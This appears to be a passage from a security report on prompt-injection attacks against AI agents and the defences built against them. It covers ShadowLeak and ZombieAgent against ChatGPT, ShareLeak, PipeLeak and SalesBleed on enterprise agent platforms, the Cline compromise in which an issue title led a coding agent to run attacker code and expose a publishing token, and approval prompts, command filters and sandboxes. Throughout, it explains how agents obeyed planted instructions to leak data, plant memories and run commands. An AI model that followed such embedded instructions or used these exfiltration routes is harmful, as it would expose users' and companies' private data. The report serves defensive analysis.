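Radware demonstrated the attack only on Gmail, though it expected the same approach to work through other connected services, such as Google Drive, Outlook and Teams. It reported no real victims, and an automatically written entry in the OECD's incident database, *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025), describes only potential harm. The lack of reported victims is weak evidence that nobody but the researchers used ShadowLeak, because a victim would have had little chance of noticing. OpenAI was better placed to look for earlier attacks, but does not mention doing so in its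 2026 posts on the subject.

### ZombieAgent and the gap in the first fix

After ShadowLeak, OpenAI restricted ChatGPT to opening web addresses exactly as it received them, with nothing added. On 8 January, Radware (2026) announced a way around this rule, which it called ZombieAgent.

OpenAI's rule dealt with whether the agent had altered an address, but data could leak whenever private text determined which request the agent made. Suppose a stranger supplies two complete links, and the agent chooses between them based on something in the user's mailbox. When the agent opens one, the stranger learns the answer to a yes-or-no question, even though neither link contains private text. Enough such choices can reveal a name.

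Radware's *ZombieAgent* also describes attacks that began with a file the user shared with ChatGPT. The file could plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory, much as a hostile web page could in Copilot's. OpenAI had tried to stop attackers from combining memory with connected accounts. A chat that had used connected accounts could not then use memory, and ChatGPT would not open an attacker's link stored in memory. But a chat could still read memory first and a connected mailbox afterwards. The planted instructions could therefore make the agent read an email from the attacker and carry out the instructions in it before answering each new message.

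The researchers also altered a stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice. This attack didn't need to send data out, so no limit on web requests would have stopped it.

In another test, ChatGPT collected email addresses from the inbox and passed them to the attacker's server, which sent the same hostile email to each one. ChatGPT therefore did not need permission to send mail. Greshake and colleagues had predicted this kind of spread in 2023.

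Radware reported ZombieAgent on 26 September 2025, 23 days after OpenAI marked ShadowLeak as resolved. Bugcrowd reproduced the attack on 30 September, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. As with ShadowLeak, Radware describes only its own tests. According to a January 2026 news article, *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, OpenAI's second fix restricted which links from emails ChatGPT may open, and links in a well-known public index were among those allowed.

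### Checking whether an address is already public

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (28 January 2026) describes a check that runs before an agent opens an address automatically. The check relies on a crawler, a program that explores the public web and records the addresses it finds. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts. If it has already recorded the exact address, the agent can open it. Otherwise, the software tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning.

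The URL of a news article would normally pass the check. The same URL with an employee's home address added to the end would fail, because no such page existed on the public web before the conversation. The check does not need to recognise the home address as personal data, so changing the form of the data does not help the attacker.

OpenAI checks the complete address, so a familiar domain name is not enough to pass. It chose this check over a list of trusted sites, partly because many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, much as Teams and Bing relayed data in the Copilot attacks.

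The check makes theft much slower but does not stop it, because the agent's choice of page can still reveal information. If an attacker can observe visits to *N* indexed pages, each request reveals at most log₂ *N* bits. For 1,000 pages that is about ten bits, or roughly two letters of text, whereas an address the model writes freely can hold whole sentences.

The security blog Embrace The Red reached a similar conclusion. Its author had reported data theft through ChatGPT's images in early 2023, and OpenAI added its first safeguard that December. The blog's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* calls the new check a significant improvement but notes that small leaks remain possible. It suggests storing pages for a short time or refusing repeat visits within a session to limit how much an attacker could learn. It also warns that OpenAI's developers have to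 apply the check in every product. The earlier safeguard had been missing from the Mac and iPhone apps.

A user can also approve a request that should have been blocked. OpenAI argues that strict site lists cause so many warnings that people learn to click through them. OpenAI's own warnings carry the same risk if they appear often. The check also does not establish that a page is truthful or free of hostile instructions.

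By March 2026 OpenAI had extended the mechanism, which it calls Safe Url, to searches and page visits in Deep Research. OpenAI says that most attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses, and that Safe Url is for cases where the model has been deceived. It doubts that filtering incoming text would be enough, because recognising a well-written attack is much like recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. It compares an agent to a customer service worker whose employer caps refunds because some customers will lie. *The Framing Gap* (2026) found that ChatGPT leaked no data in 48 valid trials of such attacks, while a model reached directly through OpenAI's developer interface leaked data in up to 100% of trials. The study could not determine which part of the product caused the difference.

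### What Lockdown Mode switches off

Lockdown Mode, the optional setting that Willison welcomed, goes further by removing many of the features that contact outside servers. OpenAI introduced it for Enterprise and several other institutional plans on 13 February 2026 and began offering it to personal accounts on 4 June, according to its *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* lists the setting's effects.

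| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only |
| Images | May not appear in ordinary answers; no fetching from the web |
| Deep Research and agent mode | Off |
| Canvas, an editor for text and code | Generated code cannot use the network |
| File downloads for analysis | Off; files that the user uploads still work |
| Memory, uploads and shared conversations | No change |
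| Codex's network access | No change |
| Apps in company-managed workspaces | Administrators decide |

When the agent opens a stored page, it reads a copy that OpenAI already holds, so no request reaches the attacker. The setting would have stopped ShadowLeak, which depended on Deep Research, and ZombieAgent's live web requests. Memory stays on, though, so a false memory could still distort ChatGPT's answers.

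Apps are the main remaining gap for companies. An app that can post a message or edit a record can leak data if an outsider can see the result. OpenAI advises administrators not to allow such actions unless they know who can see the results. It also says that newly discovered techniques or unforeseen combinations of features could still leak data.

OpenAI considers Lockdown Mode unnecessary for most users. It marks certain network features with an "Elevated Risk" label, and its September 2026 help page, *Elevated Risk labels*, acknowledges that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address some of these risks. An employee who connects a mailbox to Deep Research without Lockdown Mode therefore relies on the model's training and Safe Url for protection.

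### Public forms that reached customer records

Companies use platforms such as Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce to build agents that handle enquiries from the public. In April 2026 Capsule Security described an attack on each platform, which it named ShareLeak and PipeLeak respectively. CSO, a security news outlet, reported that both attacks began with text in a form that outsiders could fill in. ShareLeak used a SharePoint form, and PipeLeak used a sales enquiry form.

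The company's agent later processed the submission and followed the instructions in it. Because the agent could read customer records and send email, it could send those records to the attacker. No employee had to click on anything. The platforms had not stopped the agents from treating a stranger's text as instructions, and the agents' permissions made that failure more harmful. An agent that sorts enquiries may need to read one submission and file it, which does not require access to every customer's details or the ability to email any address.

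According to Claw Times, Capsule reported ShareLeak to Microsoft on 24 November 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026. The flaw, CVE-2026-21520, has a severity score of 7.5. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, classifies it in *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) as command injection, a category that existed long before language models.

Accounts differ on how well the patch worked and whether anyone used the flaw. Claw Times wrote that the patch did not fully prevent data theft, but Microsoft's status fields, reproduced in STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), list an official fix and no exploitation. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce*, an automatically written entry, says that attackers exploited the flaws, but it names no victim and may be based on Capsule's demonstrations rather than real attacks.

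Salesforce at first called PipeLeak "configuration-specific", CSO reported, which placed much of the responsibility on how customers set up their agents. Claw Times later quoted the company as saying it had "remediated the specific scenario described". Salesforce also made human confirmation the default for actions that involve email. The new default matters more than fixing one scenario, because it protects customers who never adjust the settings. However, employees then have to read and approve messages that their company wanted to automate.

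Salesforce's fix for ForcedLeak, an earlier Agentforce flaw (The Hacker News, 2025), dealt with images and links, so it could not have stopped PipeLeak, which sent data by email.

A third set of flaws, SalesBleed, became public in September 2026. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that attackers could extract customer records through DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. A DNS lookup can carry data in the requested name, which the server responsible for that name can record. The safeguard adopted after PipeLeak, confirmation before an email is sent, would not cover such a lookup. *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026) reports that the attack again started with a public enquiry form and required no click. Attackers could also use Agentforce to post phishing messages, which try to trick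 people into giving up secrets, in the workplace chat program Slack. Zenity Labs found the flaws, and Salesforce fixed them.

### Which records the customer can get

In ShadowLeak, the request containing the stolen data went directly from OpenAI's servers to the attacker's. Its full address could appear in their logs but not in the customer's. According to KBI Media's *Radware Reveals ZombieAgent Zero-Click Vulnerability Enabling Silent AI Agent Takeover*, Radware said that the ZombieAgent theft likewise produced no logs on the user's device and no traffic through the company's firewall. Even a company that decrypted and inspected all its web traffic would have seen only an employee using ChatGPT.

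Unless someone had deleted it, the customer would still have had the hostile email, along with the user's conversation with ChatGPT. The mail provider might also have recorded that ChatGPT read the mailbox, as the user had asked. From these records, the customer could tell that an attack was possible, but not that data had left.

Radware recommends removing hidden text from emails before an agent reads them, but considers this far less effective than comparing the agent's actions with the user's request. For a hosted agent, this comparison requires the provider to supply a record of the actions, preferably before they take effect. Radware was testing a product for protecting agents when it published ShadowLeak.

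OpenAI's Compliance Platform gives administrators some records, which OpenAI says cover app usage, shared data and connected sources. Only eligible Enterprise and Edu customers can get these records, depending on their settings, and turning on Lockdown Mode does not add any. OpenAI's description does not mention the address of each page that an agent opens, which an investigator would need for ShadowLeak. A customer can ask whether OpenAI keeps those addresses, for how long, and whether it will search them for a known attacker's server.

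Companies that use Copilot Studio have more evidence to examine. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-21520* recommends collecting audit logs from Copilot Studio, the Power Platform it belongs to, and Microsoft's sign-in service, and replacing any passwords or access tokens that an exposed agent could have used. In an attack like ShareLeak, the stranger's form submission should still be in the company's own SharePoint site, and an email sent from a company account would normally appear in its mail records. An investigator could then connect the submission to the email without waiting for the provider.

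## The Cline compromise, from an issue title to a stolen publishing token

The Cline compromise was a real attack, unlike the researchers' tests described so far. On 17 February 2026, an unknown person used a stolen access token to publish an altered version of Cline's software. Users downloaded it about 4,000 times before the company withdrew it about eight hours later. The attacker most likely got the token through an AI agent that Cline had set up to answer bug reports.

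Cline is a coding agent that programmers use inside a code editor or as a command-line program. Its source code is in a public GitHub repository, where anyone with an account can open an issue, a post that reports a bug or asks for a feature. GitHub also runs Cline's build pipeline. Some of the pipeline's jobs start at a set time, and others when something happens in the repository, such as a new issue. Finished versions of the command-line program go to npm, a public package registry from which computers download software and updates.

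### Timeline

Most of the dates come from three accounts. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who reported the weakness, wrote *Clinejection* (2026), and Cline published its own *Post-mortem* (2026). *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) reconstructs the attacker's activity from a public archive of GitHub events. Times are in UTC.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
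| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds a job in which an AI agent reads each new issue | Cline |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the weakness privately, through GitHub and by email | Khan |
| 2 January | Khan's test issues are visible on a public copy of the repository | Bargury |
| 8 January to 7 February | Khan tries to reach Cline three more times and gets no real answer | Khan |
| 28 January | Another account opens an issue with planted instructions in Cline's own repository | Bargury |
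| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's nightly release jobs fail in an unusual way | Khan |
| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings; Cline removes the agent's job within 30 minutes and starts replacing its tokens | Cline |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked all the old tokens | Khan |
| 17 February, 11:26 | The attacker publishes version 2.3.0 on npm with a token that still works | Cline |
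| 17 February, 19:23 | Cline releases a clean version, 2.4.0, and withdraws 2.3.0 minutes later | Khan |

In Bargury's reconstruction, the attack began twelve days before Khan's article. Cline removed the agent's job on 9 February, so anyone who stole the token through that job had done so by then. The release came eight days after Khan's disclosure, and Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes the events in that order, which can make the release look like a result of the disclosure.

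### The permissions behind each stage

The new job used Anthropic's Claude Code to sort and answer issues. Cline let any GitHub user start it by opening an issue, and the job copied the issue's title into the agent's instructions. If Cline had limited the job to people with permission to change the repository, the attacker's issue would not have started the agent, but the restriction would also have defeated much of the job's purpose, which was to save the maintainers from answering strangers' reports themselves.

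The agent could use a shell, write files and browse the web. In Khan's tests, the planted text led it to install a package he had prepared. A package can contain an install script, which npm runs automatically during installation, so the model had no chance to inspect the code before it ran.

Cline had restricted the job's GitHub token, which could read the source code but not change it, and could write only to issues. According to Khan, the only secret directly exposed was the key to Cline's Anthropic account. But the agent's shell undid much of this protection by letting a stranger run any program inside the job. Cline later called the arrangement "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". Khan recommended limiting the agent to reading files and running a few necessary GitHub commands, in line with the principle of least privilege. Without a shell, the agent could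 not have run the program the attacker needed for the next stage.

That stage used the build cache, where jobs save files such as downloaded packages so that later jobs finish sooner. On GitHub, all jobs on a repository's main branch shared one cache, even if their settings never mentioned it. Code running in the issue job could therefore plant altered files for another job to load. One such job published a test version of Cline every night and held the tokens needed to publish it. If that job loaded altered files, the attacker's code would run with access to those tokens.

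Cline's production release job did not use the cache. Keeping the cache out of the nightly job as well would have stopped the attack at this step, though it would have added a few minutes to each build. Cline made that change on 9 February. GitHub later announced in *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), published on 26 June, that jobs started by untrusted events can now read the shared cache but not write to it. This should cover jobs like Cline's, which any stranger could start.

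Cline's tokens for test releases could also publish production releases, so a stolen one could endanger ordinary users. The two stores that carry its editor extension, the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, tie a token to the publisher, and Cline published its test and production extensions under the same identity. npm can limit a token to one package, but Cline used the same package for both kinds of release.

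Cline told Khan that its production releases had required a maintainer's approval. But that requirement applied to the release job, and anyone who held the token could publish to npm without running the job. Khan advised Cline to publish test versions as a separate package with separate credentials. A thief could then have reached only the people who had chosen to install test versions.

### Short-lived publishing credentials

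The attacker was able to use the npm token on 17 February, at least eight days after stealing it, because it had not expired. With trusted publishing, the registry accepts a credential that GitHub issues to a particular job and that expires soon afterwards, so one stolen in early February would no longer have worked.

Accounts differ on whether Cline already had this protection. grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), a widely shared article by a security vendor, says that it did not, but the registry's data suggests that it did. Likhith (2026) found in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* that earlier releases had come from GitHub through trusted publishing. Plate (2026) concluded in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* that Cline had turned on trusted publishing but had not turned off ordinary tokens. This fits Cline's statement that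 it now publishes "exclusively" through GitHub. Trusted publishing gives little protection against a stolen token if ordinary tokens still work.

A May 2026 attack on TanStack, a family of open-source tools for building websites, showed a further limit. According to InfoQ (2026), an outsider used a proposed code change to plant files in the shared cache, and TanStack's release job later loaded them. The malware then used trusted publishing to publish infected packages from inside that job, without the attackers ever stealing an npm token.

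Short-lived credentials would therefore have stopped the release of 17 February, but not an attacker who published while still inside the nightly job. Cline also needed to keep the shared cache out of that job. The TanStack attack worked without an AI agent, so the cache was a weakness even without one. At Cline, the agent let anyone who could write an issue title reach it.

### What Khan demonstrated and what the attacker did

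Khan demonstrated the first part of the chain on a copy of the repository, where an issue title made the agent run code he chose. This worked every time, though he does not say how many times he tried. He inferred the later stages from Cline's settings and from his experience with the same cache weakness in other projects. In a later note, which the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026) reproduces, Khan stressed that he had not overtly tested Cline's own repository.

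The copy was public, as Khan later confirmed, so others could read his test issues. Bargury thinks the attacker probably found them, because the text planted on 28 January closely resembled Khan's. But the attacker could also have found the weakness independently, since the general pattern had been public since early December.

The account that opened the issue had a name similar to that of GitHub's own automation. It closed the issue about five minutes later and gave it a harmless title. The issue has since disappeared from GitHub, but Bargury recovered the original title from the public archive. The account opened and closed more test issues until 31 January.

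The nightly jobs started to fail that day. A clean-up step ended without any output, which Khan recognised as a sign of a cache-tampering tool he had published. He says genuine failures of that step are extremely rare. He could not tell whether the intruder had got in through the issue job, but he considered it the most obvious path.

Cline's post-mortem confirms that the job was vulnerable, that it shared a cache with the nightly release job, and that someone used an exposed npm token. It describes how an attacker could get from the issue to the token, but does not state that this attacker did so. The Hacker News (2026) is less careful and reports that this is "exactly what happened". The issue, the failed jobs and the later use of the token together make that path very likely, but none of these accounts includes a record of the token leaving the nightly job.

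The attacker's motive is also uncertain. Bargury found that the same account had tested a different weakness a day earlier, in a repository that the software company New Relic had set up for such tests. He concludes that the attacker was probably a bug hunter giving a demonstration. The harmless contents of the release support this view, but publishing it to thousands of users went well beyond a demonstration.

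### An unanswered report and a token left active

Cline had 27 days between Khan's report and the attacker's first issue. Removing one job during that period would have prevented the attack, and the company removed it within half an hour of Khan going public. Cline later told him that its response time had been "unacceptable".

On 9 February the company replaced the tokens for the two extension stores, but it deleted the wrong npm token. It then checked npm's management page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens even though the stolen one was still active.

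On 10 February an anonymous sender told Khan that they held valid Cline tokens for npm and OpenVSX. Khan forwarded the message to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked every earlier token. Cline's correction to Khan, sent after the release, shows that it discovered its mistake only on 17 February, although grith dates the discovery to 11 February and Snyk lists a second token replacement that day. Trying the old token would have shown whether it still worked, and Cline now requires staff to test the credential itself.

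The successful part of the clean-up mattered a good deal, because an attacker with a working token for one of the extension stores could have put any code into an update of Cline's editor extension. Khan cites a figure of 5 million installations for the extension, and many of them update automatically.

Afterwards, Cline audited everything it had published between 21 December and 17 February. It matched the extension releases to authorised jobs and compared the npm packages file by file with the source code. The only unauthorised release it found was version 2.3.0.

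### One added line in version 2.3.0

The main program file in the attacker's version of Cline was identical, byte for byte, to the one in the previous version, 2.2.3. Apart from the version number, the only change was one line in the package's description file. That line was an install script that installed OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI agent that can run commands and read files on its owner's computer.

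Users had little reason to notice. Cline came from its usual address and worked as before, and npm ran the script automatically. A comparison of the program files would have found no difference, and a malware scanner would have found nothing harmful in OpenClaw. The 4,000 downloads in eight hours would not have stood out either, since Plate reports 418,545 downloads in the 30 days up to the release, an average of about 4,650 every eight hours. The downloads may not have reached 4,000 developers' machines, the number in grith's title, because automated jobs also download packages and one machine can download a package repeatedly.

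StepSecurity, the company Likhith writes for, flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared. Its monitoring system checks how a package reached the registry as well as what it contains. An ordinary user account had published this version, instead of the automated GitHub system used for earlier ones. The release also lacked a provenance attestation, a signed record that links a package to its source code and the job that built it. Endor Labs, where Plate works, noticed the same two changes and the new install script by comparing the release with earlier ones.

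Despite the early warning, Cline took nearly eight hours to replace the package. Such an alert protects only those who receive it and act on it. StepSecurity sells a check that rejects packages less than two days old, which would have blocked version 2.3.0 for its customers. Developers can look for missing attestations themselves, but Plate points out that this is practical only for packages they choose directly. Each of those packages may depend on hundreds of others.

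Researchers disagree about how dangerous the release was. Likhith describes OpenClaw as a lasting foothold, with a background service that could give an attacker access to files and passwords. Plate says the script installed OpenClaw without starting that service, and compares the attack to a prank. He saw no need for users to change their passwords, but Snyk advised them to replace any credentials on the affected machine. Plate's reading better fits the script, which contained only an installation command. The Hacker News reports that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

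The official advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), has a low severity rating, which is reasonable for what the package did. Bargury objects that the rating should be as high as possible, which is also reasonable if it is meant to reflect what the attacker could have published with the same token.

npm has since changed the default that made the added line effective. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that npm will no longer run the install scripts of a project's dependencies, the packages it relies on, unless the project allows them. Gooding (2026), in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, reports that the new version came out on 8 July and also begins to phase out publishing tokens that bypass two-factor login. The new default should make both uses of install scripts in the Cline case harder. It would not have contained the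 agent itself, which could have run an attacker's program through its shell in other ways.

### How common the configuration was

The general weakness was already public when Cline added its job. Daelman described it for Aikido Security in *PromptPwnd* on 4 December 2025. In the pattern he found, a build pipeline puts text from strangers into an agent's instructions and gives the agent powerful tools and tokens. Aikido found this pattern at at least five Fortune 500 companies.

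One affected project was Google's repository for Gemini CLI, its coding agent. The agent in that repository answered issues and could use only a few commands, one of which edited the text of an issue. On a private copy with test credentials, Aikido got the agent to write its secret tokens into an issue, which anyone could have read in a public repository. Limiting an agent to a few commands is therefore not enough if one of them can send data out. Google fixed the problem within four days of Aikido's report.

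By default, Claude Code's GitHub job starts only for users who have permission to change the repository. Daelman warned that the setting that removes this limit "should be considered extremely dangerous". Cline used that setting 17 days later. OpenAI's Codex has a similar default, and Daelman says a project would also have to weaken a second setting to become vulnerable.

The five large companies Aikido identified show that Cline's mistake was not isolated, but they don't show how common it is, because Aikido does not say how many companies it examined. CyberScoop reported that Aikido was withholding some of its evidence while it worked with the companies concerned. Aikido also sells tools that look for such settings.

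*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) gives a sense of how many projects could make the same mistake. A GitHub search in September 2026 found about 30,300 pipeline files that mentioned Claude Code's GitHub job, 2,200 that mentioned Codex's and 1,600 that mentioned Gemini's. These figures show how widely projects use such agents, but not how many projects let strangers start them.

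The same researchers ran attacks on real GitHub jobs in temporary repositories. The secrets are often in files that GitHub creates while a job runs, and simulated tests leave these files out. AgentDojo, a simulated test of agents' resistance to injected instructions, wrongly predicted that 10 of the 14 attack routes that worked on GitHub would fail.

Most of the models resisted instructions in the text of an issue or a proposed code change. None of the four attacks of this kind worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, but Claude Opus 4.5, the model in Cline's job, had followed the instructions in Khan's text every time. These results do not contradict each other, because the models and the attacks differed. Still, a project should not rely on a model because it resisted a few known attacks. Isbarov and colleagues ran each attack five times, and they note that an attack that fails all five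 times could still have a true success rate of up to 43%.

Attacks worked much better through a less obvious route, the file of project instructions that coding agents look for in a repository and treat as coming from the owner. An outsider can include such a file in a proposed change, and the agent may load it before reviewing that change. Seven of the nine models followed both attacks of this type, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both. Some of the attacks stole tokens, and others got the agent to overlook a security flaw in the proposed code.

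The researchers then tested defences against nine attacks that had all worked on an undefended agent. Five still worked after the researchers removed the agent's shell. Four of these affected the agent's judgement of the code, which requires no command, and the fifth ran up the project's bill for the model. Removing the shell would have been enough to stop a chain like Cline's, where the attacker had to run a program.

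Ignoring contributions from people outside a trusted list stopped all nine attacks, but newcomers no longer got an automatic review. Another defense combined three measures: removing the shell, not leaving the job's token in its files, and deleting instruction files before the agent starts. It left two attacks working and still let the agent complete four of five ordinary reviews.

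## Approvals, command filters and sandboxes in coding agents

Cline's agent ran in a build pipeline with nobody present to refuse a command. Planted text can also lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code on a developer's own computer, even though somebody is usually present there. In June 2026, Tenet Security described such an attack, which it named "agentjacking". The hostile text arrived through Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites and apps.

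### Agentjacking

Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, reports that an outsider could submit a false error report to a company's Sentry project. When a developer asked a coding agent to fix outstanding errors, the agent fetched the report through an MCP connection. The planted text looked like Sentry's own repair advice, so the agent followed it and ran the attacker's code with all of the developer's permissions. Tenet warned that such code could steal build-pipeline credentials, read private repositories, compromise cloud systems and give the attacker lasting access.

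Tenet says it confirmed the weakness against more than 100 real targets, with a success rate of 85% across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Muncaster does not give a rate for each product or say which approval or sandbox settings the agents used. Those settings matter because Codex, for example, normally asks before it runs a command that needs the internet. Tenet also found at least 2,388 organisations whose Sentry projects would accept a false report. That count covers organisations that could receive hostile text, whether or not they let an agent read it. Tenet specialises in securing AI agents, so it has an interest in the threat looking large.

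The agents ran the code even when instructed to ignore untrusted data. Tenet says that web firewalls and ordinary security software on the computer raised no alerts because there was nothing malicious for them to detect. Muncaster's article includes no reply from Sentry or the makers of the agents. Tenet advises companies to check which of their agents' tools return text from outsiders, and which controls could stop that text from leading to a command.

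### Human approval and approval fatigue

The simplest control is an approval prompt. Before each tool call, the software pauses and shows the developer the proposed action, such as the text of a command. The developer can allow it once, decline it, or save a rule so that similar commands no longer trigger a prompt.

Coding agents differ in which actions need the developer's approval. In its manual mode, Claude Code asks before running commands or changing files, unless the developer's rules already allow the action. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex can normally edit files and run commands inside the project folder without asking, but needs approval to change files elsewhere or use the network. GitHub Copilot in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, runs common read-only commands automatically but needs approval for riskier ones, such as those that delete files, according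 to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*.

People who approve many requests in a row tend to stop reading them closely, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, and a careful reader would approve those too, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, so they evidently do not approve everything by habit.

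In an experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work on a coding task, and partway through replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers may do better at work. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing most prompts with an automated check. Even so, a control that missed six out of seven dangerous commands would have to improve a great deal before a company could rely on it.

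In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier judges each tool call and blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, and did equally well in long sessions. In a separate test with deliberately hostile actions, designed by the safety company Apollo Research, it missed 7% after improvements. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

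Codex has a similar option, Auto-review, in which a second agent judges the requests that would otherwise go to the user. OpenAI reports that sessions with Auto-review stop for human approval about 200 times less often, and that the reviewer approves around 99% of the requests it receives. Like the 97% for human users, this rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many requests were dangerous. If the review hits an error or times out, Codex does not carry out the action.

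By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had created a rule that let some shell commands run without a permission prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips these prompts altogether.

### Command filters

A command filter checks the text of a command against a set of rules, then runs it, asks for approval or refuses it. An allowlist is the strictest kind. Users of OpenAI's Codex can set rules that allow, forbid or require a prompt for commands that begin with particular words and would run outside the sandbox. VS Code runs a line that combines several commands without a prompt only if every part matches a rule that permits it and no part matches a rule that requires approval. Setting a command to "false" in these rules makes VS Code ask before running it, although an owner might assume that the setting forbids the command.

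A filter has to predict what a command will do from its wording. This is difficult because the shell interprets the text before running anything, and people can write the same operation in many ways. A short, familiar command can also start a lot of other code. For example, the command that runs a project's tests executes whatever is in the test files, and installing a package may run the package's own script, as happened with Cline.

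An interpreter is a program that runs code written in a language such as Python, so a user who approves all Python commands has approved any program written in Python. In Anthropic's figures, 5% allowed any shell command outright, and another 43% had interpreter rules that were essentially equivalent in practice. In auto mode, Claude Code sets such broad rules aside so that the classifier still checks the command.

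Adversa AI, a security company, found that attackers could get past the command filters of 10 out of 11 popular open-source agents, with Continue as the exception, according to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026). Microsoft calls its own filter in VS Code "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary".

Filters are still useful because they let harmless commands run without approval and can catch honest mistakes. For example, Claude Code asks for approval before running a command that it recognises as deleting the working folder or another critical location. Anthropic describes this check as "a permission gate, not a sandbox" and tells developers to use file controls if they want to limit what an agent can write.

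Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* distinguishes approval, whether by a person or a rule, which determines whether an action can run without confirmation, from sandboxing, which limits the files and network addresses a running process can reach. The operating system checks every attempt by the command, or any program it starts, to open a file or make a connection, regardless of how the command was worded.

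### What the sandboxes limit

The three products have quite different defaults. The table describes local sessions with the sandbox on and all other settings unchanged. Copilot's column covers its command-line program, because some defaults differ in its desktop app.

| | Claude Code | Codex | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off until the user enables it | On | Off until the user enables it |
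| Where commands can write | Project and temporary folders | Project and temporary folders | Project and temporary folders, some build caches |
| Internet access | Asks about each new site, or a classifier decides | Off | On |
| Login secrets | Readable unless the user protects them | User can block reads of chosen files | Placeholders for Git and GitHub logins |

Copilot's sandboxes are the newest of these. GitHub (2026) released them as a public preview on 2 June, at first mainly to isolate shell commands.

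Restricting where a command can write protects the rest of the computer, but some files inside the project folder are dangerous too. A coding agent or code editor may load its settings from that folder, so a command that changed them could gain wider access later. Claude Code's sandbox therefore blocks changes to its own configuration and to files that a shell runs when it starts. Codex makes its configuration folder and the project's version-control data read-only. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in July that leading agents were open to escapes in which trusted software outside the sandbox reads what the agent has produced.

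Limits on reading are looser. By default, sandboxed commands in Claude Code can read almost the entire computer, including files that hold passwords and keys. Anthropic provides no list of credential files to block, so users have to name the files themselves. Copilot allows less reading outside the project, but according to GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings*, it does allow access to developer tools' settings, including stored package registry tokens. Because Copilot's sandbox also leaves internet access on, an owner worried about data theft should change at least one of these defaults.

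**Network limits.** A sandbox can cut off the network completely or send traffic through a proxy, a program that makes connections on behalf of others. In Claude Code this works as follows:

1. The operating system blocks the command's direct route to the network.
2. The command sends its request to a proxy, which runs on the same computer but outside the sandbox.
3. The proxy compares the name of the requested site with the lists of allowed and denied sites.
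4. If the site is on neither list, the user or the auto mode classifier normally decides. A stricter setting refuses all unlisted sites without asking.

Small differences in the settings have large effects. In Codex, turning on network access allows unrestricted connections unless the user also turns on the proxy, which is a separate setting. Copilot allows every site until the owner adds the first "allow" rule, after which it blocks almost everything else. When such rules exist, Copilot's sandbox forces all connections through the proxy on macOS and Linux. On Windows it does not, so programs that don't use the proxy can bypass the rules.

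The proxy normally checks only the name of the site, because the data sent to it is encrypted. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let data leak, because anyone may have an account on an approved site. PromptArmor's test of Claude Cowork exposed the same weakness. Anthropic also warns that code in the sandbox may be able to reach sites outside the approved list, because the proxy relies on the site name that the code supplies. Companies that need more certainty can install their own proxy to decrypt and inspect the traffic.

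**Credentials.** Many commands need a secret, such as a token for uploading code. Claude Code and Copilot can give the command a placeholder instead. The command includes the placeholder in its request, and the proxy replaces it with the real secret only if the request is going to an approved site. An attacker who steals the placeholder cannot use it elsewhere. Copilot does this automatically for Git and GitHub logins, but Claude Code users have to set it up. The cloud version of Codex instead makes secrets available while the environment is being prepared and removes them before the agent starts.

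Placeholders stop a hostile command from copying the token, but not from misusing it. While the command runs, it can still send requests to the approved site, and the proxy will authenticate them. This is another example of Hardy's confused deputy, so the token should still have only the permissions the task requires.

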